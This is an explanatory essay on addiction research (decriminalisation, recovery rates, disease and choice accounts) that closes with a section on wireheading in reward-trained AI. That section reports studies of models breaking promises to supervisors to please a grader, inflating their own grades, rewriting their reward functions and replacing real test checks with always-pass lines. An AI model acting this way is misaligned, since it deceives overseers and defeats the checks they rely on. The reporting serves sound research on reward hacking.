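This is good evidence against the fear that decriminalisation would cause a surge in drug use. It is much weaker evidence that decriminalisation caused the improvements, because Portugal expanded treatment at the same time. The number of people in treatment rose from about 24,000 in 1998 to 39,000 in 2008.

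Oregon went further in February 2021. It replaced criminal penalties for possession with a $100 ticket, which people could avoid by phoning a hotline for a health screening. Few called, and ignoring the ticket had little consequence. New treatment services were slow to open. Overdose deaths rose sharply, and the economist Noah Spencer estimated that the law had caused 182 extra deaths in 2021. But fentanyl, a very strong opioid, was spreading through Oregon's drug supply at about the same time, later than in many other states. When Michael Zoorob and colleagues took this into account in a 2024 study, they found no link between the law and overdose deaths. Fentanyl is the more convincing explanation, although the two changes came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

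Deaths are also a poor measure of how many people use drugs, because a deadlier supply can kill more people even if use stays the same. Oregon made possession a crime again in September 2024, so nobody will learn what decriminalization would have done there over a longer period or with better treatment.

South Dakota's results don't imply that decriminalisation should have increased drug use much. A participant there who drinks heavily is likely to be in jail by the next day. Before the reforms in Portugal and Oregon, someone using drugs at home could expect to avoid being caught on almost any night. Removing such an unlikely penalty may have little effect on whether someone uses drugs that night, even if arrest and a criminal record seriously harmed the people who were caught.

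## Is addiction a hijacked brain, a disorder of choice or both?

Most people who drink alcohol or try cocaine or cannabis never become addicted, and most of those who do eventually stop. This would be very surprising if drugs usually took over the brain permanently. But these averages may hide a smaller group who keep going back to a drug for decades, and much of the dispute about addiction is about how much weight to give that group.

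### How many users become addicted?

Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used NESARC, a large survey of US adults, to estimate the risk of dependence in *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence on nicotine* (2011) and the probability of recovery in *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine* (2010). Drug Policy Facts, a website that collects research findings, quotes their ten-year figures. "Dependent" here refers to an older diagnosis that required three of seven symptoms within a year.

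| Drug | Dependent within 10 years of first use | Ever dependent | Dependent users who later recover | Time for half to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 15.6% | 67.5% | 83.7% | 26 years |
| Alcohol | 11.0% | 22.7% | 90.6% | 14 years |
| Cocaine | 14.8% | 20.9% | 99.2% | 5 years |
| Cannabis | 5.9% | 8.9% | 97.2% | 6 years |

The lifetime figures are projections, and the recovery estimate for cocaine comes from only 408 people. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted. That is an alarming risk, but it would mean that most people who try heroin don't become addicted either.

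Nicotine is the clear exception. Cougle (2021) notes that studies typically find it the most addictive of these four drugs. But the survey counted people as nicotine users only if they had smoked at least 100 cigarettes or used other tobacco many times, so it left out anyone who tried one cigarette and disliked it. The risk of addiction also builds slowly. It is about the same as for cocaine over the first ten years, and half of the eventual cases take 27 years or more to appear.

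Nicotine may come first because cigarettes are legal, easy to buy and compatible with a day's work, while most of the harm comes late. Smokers have decades in which to become addicted and few immediate reasons to stop. Intense pleasure can't explain the ranking, since cocaine is far more intoxicating.

### How many recover?

Heyman (2013), in *Quitting Drugs*, calculated that in three US surveys, 76%, 83% and 81% of people who had ever been dependent on an illegal drug had not been dependent in the past year. An earlier survey gave 57%, but it counted people as recovered only if they had no symptoms, whereas the later ones allowed up to two. People counted as recovered may still use the drug or be dependent on another.

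Many people recover without treatment. In a US survey described by the Recovery Research Institute, 60% of people in recovery had never been treated for a drug or alcohol problem. The psychologist Stanton Peele reports NESARC figures for about 4,400 people who had once been dependent on alcohol. Of those who had received treatment, 28% were still dependent in the past year, compared with 24% of those who hadn't. People with worse problems are more likely to seek treatment, so these figures don't show that it is useless. Among the untreated, 64% were drinking without being dependent and 12% abstained, while the treated people who were no longer dependent were split almost evenly between drinking and abstaining.

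People who quit illegal drugs often mention money, fear of prison, pressure from their families or wanting to be a better parent. Heyman points out that such concerns have little or no effect on recovery from Alzheimer's disease or cancer. This is a good reason to think that recovery from addiction involves choice, although it doesn't show how hard the choice is.

### Does quitting get harder with time?

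If drugs steadily damage the ability to refuse them, people who have been addicted for longer should be less likely to quit in any given year. Heyman tested this by fitting a curve to the NESARC data:

share recovered after *Y* years = *A* × (1 − e^(−*rY*))

Here *A* is the share who eventually recover, and *r* sets how quickly. For cocaine, *A* is 0.98 and *r* is 0.17, so about 16% of those still dependent recover each year. The curve predicts that 80% will have recovered after ten years, and the survey figure was 79%. The yearly chance of recovery stayed about the same however long people had been dependent.

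Heyman also takes this as evidence against dividing addicted people into those who can quit and those who can't. Suppose half of them had a 30% chance of quitting each year and the other half had a 5% chance. In the first year 17.5% would quit. After ten years nearly everyone in the first group would have quit, and the yearly rate among those still addicted would have fallen to about 6%, but the survey found no such decline.

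This counts against the view that every year of use makes quitting harder, but doesn't refute it. As people get older they often find jobs, marry and have children, which could make quitting easier while the drug makes it harder. The survey also recorded years of dependence rather than the amount of drug people took. And so few people were still dependent on cocaine after 20 years that the survey could easily have missed a small group with little chance of quitting.

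Among people dependent on cocaine, half of white people had recovered after about three years, and half of African Americans after about eight. The drug is the same, so the difference is probably due largely to people's circumstances, such as the work available to them or how easily they can avoid the drug.

### The soldiers who came home

The sociologist Lee Robins interviewed US soldiers after they returned from Vietnam, where heroin was cheap and strong. *Lee Robins' studies of heroin use among US Vietnam veterans* (Hall and Weier, 2016) reports that 34% had used heroin there and 20% had symptoms of dependence. In their first year home, 10% tried heroin but only 1% became addicted again. That 1% is a share of all the soldiers, so it amounts to about one in twenty of those who had been addicted. Heyman similarly reports that 95% of the addicted men were in remission after one year, 88%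 after three and 96% after 24.

Missing participants can't explain this result, because the interviewers reached 96% of their target group the first time and 94% the second, according to a passage quoted on the blog Bet On It. Drug tests broadly supported the men's answers. Some critics replied that the men had never really been addicted, but if recovery proves that someone wasn't addicted, no evidence could ever show that an addicted person had recovered.

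But the men had left behind the war, the cheap heroin and the places where they used it. The choice account predicts that many would stop when heroin became harder to get and they had more to lose by using it. The incentive-sensitization theory also predicts that they would crave it less away from familiar cues. The study is strong evidence that heroin addiction can end when someone's life changes, but much weaker evidence about whether someone can recover on the street where they buy the drug.

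About 6% of the addicted men were treated, and Heyman reports that nearly 70% of the treated men relapsed, compared with under 12% of the others. The treated men probably had worse problems to begin with. A doctor who saw only those men would have formed a very different idea of heroin addiction than Robins did.

### Whom do the surveys miss?

Household surveys leave out prisoners and have trouble finding homeless people. Heyman cites a calculation that including prisoners would raise the number of addicted people by about 25%. Suppose a survey finds 100 people who were once addicted, 80 of whom have recovered, but misses another 25. If none of the 25 recovered, the true recovery rate is 80 out of 125, or 64%. If half of them did, it is 74%. For the rate to be as low as 20%, the survey would have to miss 300 people, none of whom had recovered.

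Surveys also leave out people who have died. If 20 of every 100 addicted people die before the survey and 64 of the other 80 recover, the survey will show 80% recovery, although only 64 of the original 100 got better. This bias matters most for opioids. Heilig and colleagues report that, over the long term, people addicted to opioids die at about 15 times the rate of the general population. Even among survivors, fewer than 30% were stably abstinent after 10 to 30 years.

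Other opioid studies give mixed results, partly because they measure different outcomes. In the Australian study *Patterns and Predictors of Heroin Use, Remission, and Psychiatric Health Among People with Heroin Dependence*, the share of participants who had used heroin in the past month fell from 98.7% to 24.4% over 18 to 20 years. The rate of stable abstinence could still have been low, because someone can avoid heroin for a month without having stopped for good. *Risk and protective factors for relapse after residential substance use treatment* found that abstinence 6 to 12 months after treatment generally ranged from 18% to 50% in studies of opioid users.

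Heilig and colleagues also doubt that the surveys identify addiction reliably. In one study, researchers asked people twice, five years apart, whether they had ever been dependent on alcohol. Among patients from treatment units, over 90% of those who met the criteria the first time met them again. In a community sample, only about 30% of women and 65% of men did. Some apparent recoveries may therefore be from mild problems that were never addiction. Surveys can also miss real recoveries, because people who recover and forget how bad things were aren't counted.

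The evidence suggests that most people who meet the criteria for dependence recover, but that a substantial minority do not, especially among those with severe opioid problems. Heilig and colleagues estimate from NESARC data that about 10% of people with alcohol dependence never recovered, which is a small share of those affected but over 1% of the US population.

### The case for a brain disease

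Alan Leshner, then director of the US National Institute on Drug Abuse, argued in 1997 that addiction is a brain disease. He hoped this would persuade others to treat addicted people as patients instead of blaming them. Lewis (2017), in *Addiction and the Brain*, traces the phrase "hijacked the brain" to the broadcaster Bill Moyers. He also describes a version of the disease view, associated with Nora Volkow and George Koob, in which repeated drug use makes the reward system respond more and more selectively to the drug and weakens the areas behind the forehead that help people plan and restrain themselves.

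Heilig and colleagues defend a more modest version of the view that addiction is a brain disease. They accept that many people recover and that no brain scan can diagnose addiction, but they still think something has gone wrong in the brain that makes harmful choices more likely. Genes account for roughly half of the differences in people's risk of alcohol addiction, and these genes only partly overlap with those that affect how much people drink. This suggests that addiction is more than heavy drinking. Animal experiments also show that drugs can change the circuits involved in reward and self-control.

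However, Heilig and colleagues sometimes make the disease view too easy to accept by saying it simply means that the brain is undeniably involved in addiction. The philosopher Hanna Pickard replies in *Addiction and the Meaning of Disease* that the brain is involved in all behaviour, so by this standard everything we do would be a disease. Heilig and colleagues also argue that the label is justified because it helps patients get treatment, but even if it does, that wouldn't make it true. Pickard cites an experiment in which people with mild to moderate drinking problems felt less able to change when researchers encouraged them to see addiction as a disease.

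Pickard distinguishes two meanings of "disease". It can mean a set of symptoms that tend to occur together and do harm, in which case addiction easily qualifies. Or it can mean a fault in the body that causes those symptoms. To show such a fault, we would need to know what the relevant parts of the brain are supposed to do and show that their failure to do it causes the drug use. Showing that addicted people have unusual brains isn't enough, because left-handed people are unusual too. Pickard thinks such a fault may cause drug use in some addicted people but not others. The loss of brain tissue in advanced alcoholism is a good candidate, and excessive sensitization may be another.

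### Could a healthy brain become addicted?

Heyman compares addiction to a hurricane, which does enormous damage but arises from the same processes as everyday weather. In his view, ordinary choices between the drug and everything else can add up to a ruinous pattern without any fault in the brain. The recovery figures are the best evidence for this, especially the high rate for cocaine, which strongly affects dopamine.

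The neuroscientist Lewis argues that the brain changes that the disease view emphasizes are a form of learning. Each time someone pursues a strongly desired goal, the connections between neurons change, which makes the same desire more likely next time. Falling in love involves similar changes. A drug's reward is brief and often leaves people feeling worse, so they soon want the drug again and the learning speeds up. This could explain why addiction can be so persistent and yet reversible, since people can go on learning when they stop using the drug.

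Lewis is right that brain change alone isn't evidence of disease. But ordinary learning can produce a disorder, as when someone bitten by a dog becomes too afraid to leave the house. Learning also doesn't explain the loss of brain tissue in some heavy drinkers.

Pickard illustrates the general point with a parable from the philosopher Jerome Wakefield. A newly hatched gosling becomes attached to the first suitable moving thing it sees. If that is a fox, the gosling will follow it until the fox eats it. The gosling's brain may be working as it should, but in the wrong situation. Some researchers similarly explain addiction as a mismatch between normal brains and a world with purified drugs and syringes. Gambling addiction fits this explanation well, because slot machines exploit normal learning without a drug.

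Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?*, rejects the views that addiction is always a brain disease and that it is a moral failing. She asks what the drug does for the person. Some people use drugs to cope with suffering, while others use them to harm themselves or to die. For someone who wants to harm herself, the damage is part of her reason for using the drug rather than a deterrent that failed. Other people have come to think of themselves as addicts and don't know who they would be without the drug.

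This theory explains cases that the others tend to overlook, and people plausibly become addicted for different reasons. But with so many possible reasons, one could seem to fit any case after the fact. Researchers could guard against this by recording people's reasons for using a drug before treatment, then checking, for example, whether those who use it to cope with trauma benefit most from help with the trauma.

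### Why would a plant poison be rewarding?

The hijacking account also faces an evolutionary puzzle. Many drugs come from plants, which make them as a defence against being eaten. Nicotine, for instance, poisons insects. Animals have evolved protection against such toxins, including vomiting, enzymes that break the toxins down and a dislike of bitter tastes. Presumably, a plant that rewarded animals for eating its leaves would lose more leaves, and an animal that found poison rewarding would eat too much of it. So if plant drugs simply trigger the reward system, it is strange that neither plants nor animals evolved to prevent this.

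Hagen and his colleagues propose that people evolved to take small, useful doses of these toxins, which would remove the puzzle. Pickard mentions that their hypothesis also predicts that people will be especially careful about drugs while a child's or fetus's brain is developing. That is testable, but low drug use among children wouldn't by itself be much support, because parents and laws also keep drugs away from them.

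Another, simpler answer is that a plant chemical that evolved to disrupt an insect's nerves might raise dopamine in a person by accident. Many plant toxins interfere with signals between nerve cells, and mammals use many of the same signals as insects. The effect on dopamine would rarely have mattered while people got the drug by chewing bitter leaves. Smoking, injecting and swallowing pills avoid much of the bitter taste, and smoking and injecting also deliver the drug much faster.

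The puzzle is therefore a good reason to question hijacking, but not a strong reason to reject it. It also has little bearing on synthetic drugs such as fentanyl, or on whether addicted people use drugs against their own judgement. Even if humans evolved a mechanism to regulate small doses of nicotine, it might fail completely with injected heroin.

### What does "compulsive" mean?

Both sides often argue about whether drug use is compulsive without agreeing on what that would involve. The word can mean at least three things:

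- **Irresistible:** the person would use the drug whatever the consequences or alternatives.
- **Very hard to resist:** the person can refuse, but it takes much more effort or a much larger incentive than it would take most people.
- **Against their own judgement:** the person uses the drug while thinking that doing so is a mistake.

One of these can occur without the other, as when the teacher drinks every night against her judgement but would stop at once if she learned she was pregnant.

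When psychiatrists call behaviour compulsive, they don't usually mean that it is irresistible. Their standard example is obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which someone might wash their hands until the skin is raw. In one treatment, a patient who fears contamination from dogs pats a dog and then waits before washing. Many patients manage this, and the urge weakens with practice. Critics therefore need more than evidence that addicted people sometimes refuse a drug to show that drug use isn't compulsive.

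| Evidence | Irresistible | Very hard to resist | Against their own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many patients abstain for modest rewards | Strong evidence against | Suggests it is not too hard for many, but others fail | Does not test it |
| Most dependent people eventually recover | Evidence against a permanent loss of control | Compatible, since recovery often takes years | Does not test it |
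| Many people relapse after treatment | Does not show it | Supports it | Supports it only if they still thought using was a mistake |
| Dopamine medicines give some patients strong new urges | Does not show it | Supports it | Supports it when patients disapprove of what they do |
| Drug users describe conflict and regret | Weak evidence | Some support | Some support, but regret may come later |

Someone can resist nearly every urge to take a drug and still be likely to relapse, so relapse doesn't show that people can't resist. Suppose someone who is trying to stay off a drug feels one strong urge a day and resists it 99% of the time. If each day is independent, their chance of getting through a month is about 74%, but their chance of getting through a year is under 3%. Someone who resists 99.9% of the time has a 69% chance of lasting the year, so a small difference in how often people resist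 can make a large difference in how likely they are to relapse.

Real urges aren't independent, and many people find them easier to resist over time. But the example shows that a person can have a good deal of control and still be in serious trouble. This is close to what Heilig and colleagues mean when they describe addiction as "a shift of prevailing choices that nevertheless can kill". It also explains why laboratory studies, in which people often turn down a drug, are weaker evidence about their chances of recovery than they might seem.

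Holton and Berridge take a similar middle position. They think resisting a craving is possible but tiring. Drug use can then be both chosen and compulsive, because the person acts deliberately but under pressure from a craving that most people don't face and that may not match the person's own values.

This seems the most plausible account of severe addiction, though it probably doesn't fit everyone who meets the diagnostic criteria. Many people who quit in their twenties when they find a good job may have had an ordinary preference for the drug that changed along with their lives. We know much less about how often people act against their own judgement, since researchers usually ask about it long before or after people use the drug. Asking them several times a day, including just before use, would give better evidence.

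It would also help to know what keeps a particular person using. Pickard imagines an experiment with addicted people who have both a brain fault and few good alternatives to the drug. Researchers would repair the brains of one group, improve the lives of another, and leave a third as they were. Nobody can do this yet, but researchers could run trials that compare medicines that reduce craving with help finding work or housing, and see who benefits from each. A medicine that worked wouldn't prove that its users had a disease, because drugs can also change a healthy brain. But if some people improved only with the medicine and others only with the practical help, it would be a mistake to look for a single explanation for their addiction.

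## What does human drug use imply for models of agents driven by reward?

Most people choose not to try heroin or cocaine. This is surprising under a simple theory of behaviour that is common in both neuroscience and computer science. The theory holds that people learn from a reward signal, and that anything that learns this way ends up pursuing whatever produces the most reward. Cocaine produces a strong signal more directly than food or friendship does, so according to this theory, people who know this should be keen to take it.

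The puzzle is smaller for alcohol and coffee, which most people accept. For harder drugs there are at least four possible answers. Perhaps people don't learn from reward in the way the theory supposes, or perhaps reward trains them without becoming their goal. They might pursue reward but expect drugs to take away too much of it later. Or they might judge a drug by what they care about now, and dislike the person they would become. The answer also matters for artificial agents, because computer scientists train many of them with reward and want to know whether they will wirehead given the chance.

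### Are people reward learners at all?

People inherit some of their protections against harm. They don't learn by trial and error when to vomit, and a fear of heights helps them avoid falls that would often kill them before they could learn from the mistake. Evolution might also have made people care about real outcomes, such as their children's safety, in a way that doesn't depend on their own history of reward. People also learn from what happens to others, as students seem to have done after Len Bias died.

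But there is strong evidence that people learn from reward as well. Dopamine neurons behave much as a learning rule would predict, and an inherited attachment to real outcomes would not explain why dopamine medicines make some Parkinson's patients gamble. So inheritance probably explains only part of the puzzle, and people still seem to learn largely from reward.

### Reward that trains but is not the goal

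The AI researcher Alex Turner rejects a different part of the theory. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reward strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to it, and that these are mostly not about reward. When someone eats pizza with friends after work, the taste triggers reward, which strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it'll be fun to see my friends". The person comes to care more about pizza and friends, and would come to care about reward itself mainly if they had already been choosing things for its sake.

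Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that if these proofs applied to people, we would all cross the world for cocaine. The high value of taking it would spread back to every situation that could lead to it. But real learners don't try everything, and one that did would soon die. A drug that someone has never taken has not reinforced any of their behaviour, however rewarding it would be.

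This explains well why people have so little desire for a drug they haven't tried. It explains less well why most people who use cocaine never become dependent on it, even though the drug has rewarded whatever they did to get it. Turner answers that people already have other values by the time they try the drug, and these compete with it.

Turner also concedes that most people would probably choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure, so they seem to care somewhat about how things feel. In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust behaviour directly and don't require the learner to plan with a model of the world. People clearly plan, so the technical part of his argument doesn't establish his claim about cocaine, even if that claim is right.

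### Reward over a lifetime

Perhaps people do maximise reward, and those who decline cocaine do so because it would lower their total reward. Suppose an evening on cocaine is worth 50 to the teacher and an ordinary evening is worth 10, but the cocaine makes each of the next 100 evenings worse by 1. If she gives the future full weight, she gains 40 tonight and loses 100 later, so she declines. If each day of delay removes 3% of an outcome's value, the later loss counts as only about 31, so she accepts. On this view, people who decline and many of those who get into trouble with the drug are all maximising reward, but those who decline give the future more weight.

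Much of the evidence on prices and penalties fits this. A stricter test would be to remove the later harms and see whether most people then take the drug. The soldiers in Vietnam came closer to this than any experiment could, since they were far from the jobs and families they might have lost by using heroin. More of them used it there than after they came home, so having less to lose probably did matter, although war also gave them more reason to want a drug. But even in Vietnam, about two-thirds didn't use heroin.

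A defender can say that those soldiers still feared addiction or punishment, and many probably did. But a defender can always find another cost, such as guilt, just as a choice theorist can always find a hidden reward.

A better test requires a case where everyone agrees that total reward would rise. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked for the rest of their lives while their bodies floated in a tank. People usually say they would refuse to enter it, but someone who wanted only reward should accept. This is weak evidence, because people give up nothing by refusing an imaginary machine and may doubt that it would work.

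### Planning with the values you have now

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI systems that might work like brains, gives a fuller account of such refusals in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021). He divides an agent into two parts. One makes plans and picks whichever it currently finds most desirable. The other is a simple process that adjusts those desires when reward turns out higher or lower than expected. This process pushes the whole system towards reward, but the planning part pursues whatever it desires at the time.

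The planning part also can't access how rewarding something would be until the person experiences it. So when the teacher thinks about heroin, she judges it by what she already cares about. She imagines neglecting her children and her classes, and she dislikes the idea. Heroin would make her want more heroin, which she now sees as another reason to avoid it.

The computer scientist Hibbard gave an early version of this answer in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* (2013). He said he avoided becoming addicted to methamphetamine because he expected the drug to change him so that he no longer valued his health or his wife. Turner also thinks this is why people usually don't wirehead.

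But why wouldn't the teacher learn to desire the reward signal itself? Byrnes suggests three reasons:

- **Timing:** learning may give most of the credit to whatever came just before the reward, and the signal itself arrives slightly too late.
- **Order:** children learn early that sweets bring reward. When they later learn that sweets work through signals in the brain, the reward no longer surprises them, so nothing makes the brain signals attractive. This is a case of blocking.
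- **Simplicity:** the brain may favour simple sights and tastes over abstract ideas when it assigns credit. Byrnes is less sure about this one.

He therefore expects people to have a weak drive to wirehead, where they want more reward if other things are equal, but not a strong one, where they want only reward. This fits someone who enjoys wine on Fridays but would be horrified to make wine the purpose of their life.

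Byrnes's account is less informative about people who try a drug despite knowing the risks. He accepts that desires can be inconsistent, so the same plan may seem attractive or unattractive depending on how someone thinks about it. That is surely true of people, but it makes either choice easy to explain. His account also implies that taking a drug shifts a person's values towards it. Since most people who try cocaine don't become dependent, the shift must usually be small compared with everything else they value.

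### Observations that would separate the answers

The answers make different predictions about how people behave before and after they first use a drug, and about what they would do if the drug had no delayed costs. Some of these predictions are inferences from the theories.

| Answer | Before first use | After first use | With no later costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People don't learn from reward | The drug's reward has no pull | No increase in pull | Still no pull |
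| Reward trains but is not the goal | No direct pull | Pull can grow with use | No direct pull until they try it |
| People maximise reward over time | Pull depends on the total they expect | Little change if they predicted correctly | Most informed people accept |
| People plan with present values | Depends on what they care about | Values shift somewhat towards the drug | They may decline if it would change what they care about |

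The way people start using drugs favours Turner's and Byrnes's answers. People often try a drug because their friends use it, which suggests that company or curiosity motivates them more than getting the strongest available reward signal. The cannabis beginners Howard Becker interviewed had to learn to enjoy the drug's effect.

Some people want a drug much more after first using it, which is evidence that people learn from reward. This change is less useful for testing whether people maximise reward over time. A reward maximiser's choices could also change after a few doses if the drug was better than expected or if past use had made further use more valuable.

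Researchers could ask people about two imaginary pills, both pleasant, legal and harmless to health. The first leaves everything else they want unchanged. The second is even more pleasant, but over a year it makes them lose interest in their families and not mind the loss. Someone who maximises reward should prefer the second pill, while someone who plans according to their present values should accept the first and refuse the second. The choice would still be hypothetical, but it would be more informative than a refusal to enter Nozick's machine, because people would have little reason to doubt one pill more than the other.

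### Could a capable learner still come to aim at reward?

Someone can accept Turner's account of how reward works and still expect machines to wirehead. A machine's reward is a number stored in its hardware. The behaviors that overwrite this number earn the most reward, so a training process that searches widely enough will find them. The resulting machine needn't value reward as such. Its goal might just be to keep a particular number high, as another machine's goal might be to keep a room tidy. On this view, people mostly avoid wireheading because their reward circuits are crude. A person can anticipate a drug's effects and avoid it, but the circuits respond to it only after the person has taken it.

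The weakness of this argument is that training strengthens only behaviour that occurs, so a machine that never tampers with its reward number is never rewarded for doing so. Turner adds that evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet most people don't make that their main goal. Whether a machine learns to tamper therefore depends largely on how the training process explores and on whether the machine can foresee what tampering would do to it.

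Another objection is that a training method that doesn't plan can still produce an agent that tracks reward. Suppose a programmer trains a simple network to choose between two levers, of which only the left one gives reward. If the programmer stops the training and then moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps choosing left. But suppose the programmer trains a network with a memory through many such switches and lets it see its past rewards. If the reward moves to the right lever after training stops, this network will try the left lever a few times without reward and then change to the right. Turner's claim about training methods therefore doesn't limit what the trained agents can do. The example doesn't show, however, that such an agent would tamper with its reward.

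The computer scientists Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter argued in The Decoder in 2022 that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about language models. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model that were saved at different points in its reinforcement training and had no safety training. They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are reversed. The copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

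| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader favoured finishing | Broke the promise when the grader favoured honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So the late version depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. This counts against the view that reward training leaves a system indifferent to reward, at least for language models. Language models differ from the agents Turner mostly had in mind, because they are trained on a great deal of text about graders and rewards before reinforcement training starts. Turner says in his essay that he had not yet analysed such cases. The results also don't show whether the model pursued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model that breaks a promise in order to please a grader has not wireheaded, because the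 grader still works as designed.

### The delusion box

Older work on wireheading in machines starts from agents that aim at reward by definition. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what such agents would do with a "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. They considered four idealised agents, each extremely good at planning.

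| What the agent wants | Does it use the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | It can set its reward to the maximum |
| To observe that it has reached a goal | Yes | It can show itself the right observations |
| To predict what it will observe | Yes | It can make its observations predictable |
| To learn about its environment | Not constantly | Its own invented observations hide what it wants to learn |

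The reward-seeking agent doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and it could earn an average of *r* without the box, it will use the box at the latest once

probability that the box exists > 1 / (2 − *r*)

The required probability is about 67% when *r* is 0.5 and about 91% when *r* is 0.9. A higher ordinary reward can therefore make the agent more cautious about relying on the box, but once the agent is sure enough, no ordinary reward below the maximum will stop it from using the box.

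Ring and Orseau compare this agent to a human drug user, and note that the agent can still reason and receive information about the world. They then consider agents whose own code the environment can change. Unlike Niven's wirehead, who starved in his armchair, the best reward-seeking agent in a simplified case behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival, because it must keep running to keep receiving its maximum reward.

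Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, programmed a simplified agent of this kind to search a small maze for a tile that dispenses reward. Another tile lets the agent modify itself so that everything it perceives is maximally rewarding. The agent planned six steps ahead and searched normally until the self-modification tile came within that range. It then went straight to that tile and afterwards stopped doing anything useful. Unlike a person who has never tried heroin, the agent needed no experience of the tile to seek it, because Aslanides built it to plan with reward as its goal.

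If wireheading results from an agent's design, a different design might prevent it. Hibbard proposed defining an agent's goals in terms of its model of the world, so that false observations would not count as success. Everitt and Hutter proposed that an agent should learn what to aim for by treating reward as evidence about what is valuable. They also constrain the agent's actions in a way that removes the incentive to tamper, without requiring anyone to list which actions count as tampering. Both designs resemble Byrnes's account of people, who learn from reward but come to care about something else. Hibbard admits that his design needs an accurate model of the world. Serious errors in that model, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer, would be a more urgent problem than wireheading.

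### Drugs for a snake, and needs an agent can reset

Researchers have also given artificial learners something like a drug. *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2018 paper by Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, used the computer game Snake, in which a snake grows as it eats seeds and dies if it hits a wall or itself. A normal seed was worth 20 points and made the snake one square longer. The researchers added a "drug" that was worth more points but made the snake grow much faster, so it ran out of room sooner.

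| Version | Points per drug | Growth per drug | Points per square of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug reward | 0 | 0 | – |
| Weak drug | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Strong drug | 120 | 8 | 15 |

A normal seed earned 20 points per square, so a snake that planned well would have preferred seeds. The snakes that could earn points from drugs scored less overall than those that couldn't. They also ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but that difference was not significant, and the researchers suggest that the snakes may have got stuck in a mediocre strategy. The strong drug was also supposed to satisfy a formula that guarantees addictive behaviour, but the formula required it to be worth more than 55 times as much as a seed, and it was worth only six times as much.

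The paper starts from Redish's model, but its experiment leaves out the model's central idea, a learning signal that persists even when the reward is fully expected. The drug in the experiment was a large reward with a delayed cost. The experiment is therefore better evidence that learners can handle delayed costs badly than that they can become addicted.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* tested tampering more carefully, in the experiment where agents could refill their own satiation signal. In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. It was rewarded for relieving any of three needs: to explore, to pick things up and to open doors. When agents had an extra action that reset all three needs at once, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they learned in 0 of 20 runs with the action and 20 of 20 without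 it.

These agents were not maximising their reward. An ideal agent would have used the reset once or twice and still reached the goal, earning a total reward of at least 1.46, whereas the trained agents earned about 0.7. They behaved almost at random, and at one setting they used the reset less often than chance. The paper concludes that it is safer to say they failed to learn the task than that they learned to tamper.

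This supports Turner's claim that training with reward doesn't reliably produce agents that maximise it, and his essay covers the training method used. But it isn't very reassuring, because easy relief ruined the agents' performance anyway. Something similar could happen to a person who never decides that a drug matters more than work, but who loses the motivation to work because relief is always available.

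Raising the penalty for each reset from 0.01 to 0.1 increased the number of runs that solved the task from 3 of 20 to all 20. The larger penalty was still only about 13% of the 0.75 that the first reset of an episode was worth. The study's prediction was that agents would keep pressing and failing at the larger penalty.

### Language models that grade themselves

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* tested a simpler kind of control over reward. It trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarising news articles in one sentence. There were three conditions:

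- **Control:** the model did the task, and its reward was its true score.
- **Honest:** the model also graded its own answer, but its reward was still its true score.
- **Self-grade:** the model graded its own answer, and that grade was its reward.

Comparing the honest and self-grade conditions isolates the effect of controlling the reward, because the model graded itself in both. If a top grade always gives a reward of 1 and honest work would earn at most 0.2, a model driven by reward should give itself the top grade, since doing so earns at least 0.8 more in every round.

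When Llama's grades for its own summaries set its reward, its reward rose to about 0.95, while its true score was about 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Its grades averaged about 0.92 above its true scores when they set its reward and about 0.55 above in the honest condition, so a good part of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Inflation was much smaller for film reviews, at about 0.20. Mistral also inflated its grades in arithmetic, but still got about 75% of the answers right.

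These results show that control over reward can cause wireheading, but the comparison with drug use is loose. The models had to grade themselves in every round, so they couldn't decline to try the "drug". Once a model happened to give a high grade, training strengthened that behaviour, whether or not the model understood why. So the experiment has little bearing on why informed people refuse a first dose. It is closer to what might happen to someone who had to take a drug every day.

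Larger language models have sometimes tampered with their reward more directly. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to. This happened less than 1% of the time, and further training did not eliminate it. The review cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training. In the test setting of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model that can edit the code that checks its programs cheats by replacing real checks with lines that always pass. This comes close to the delusion box, although the researchers deliberately gave the model access.

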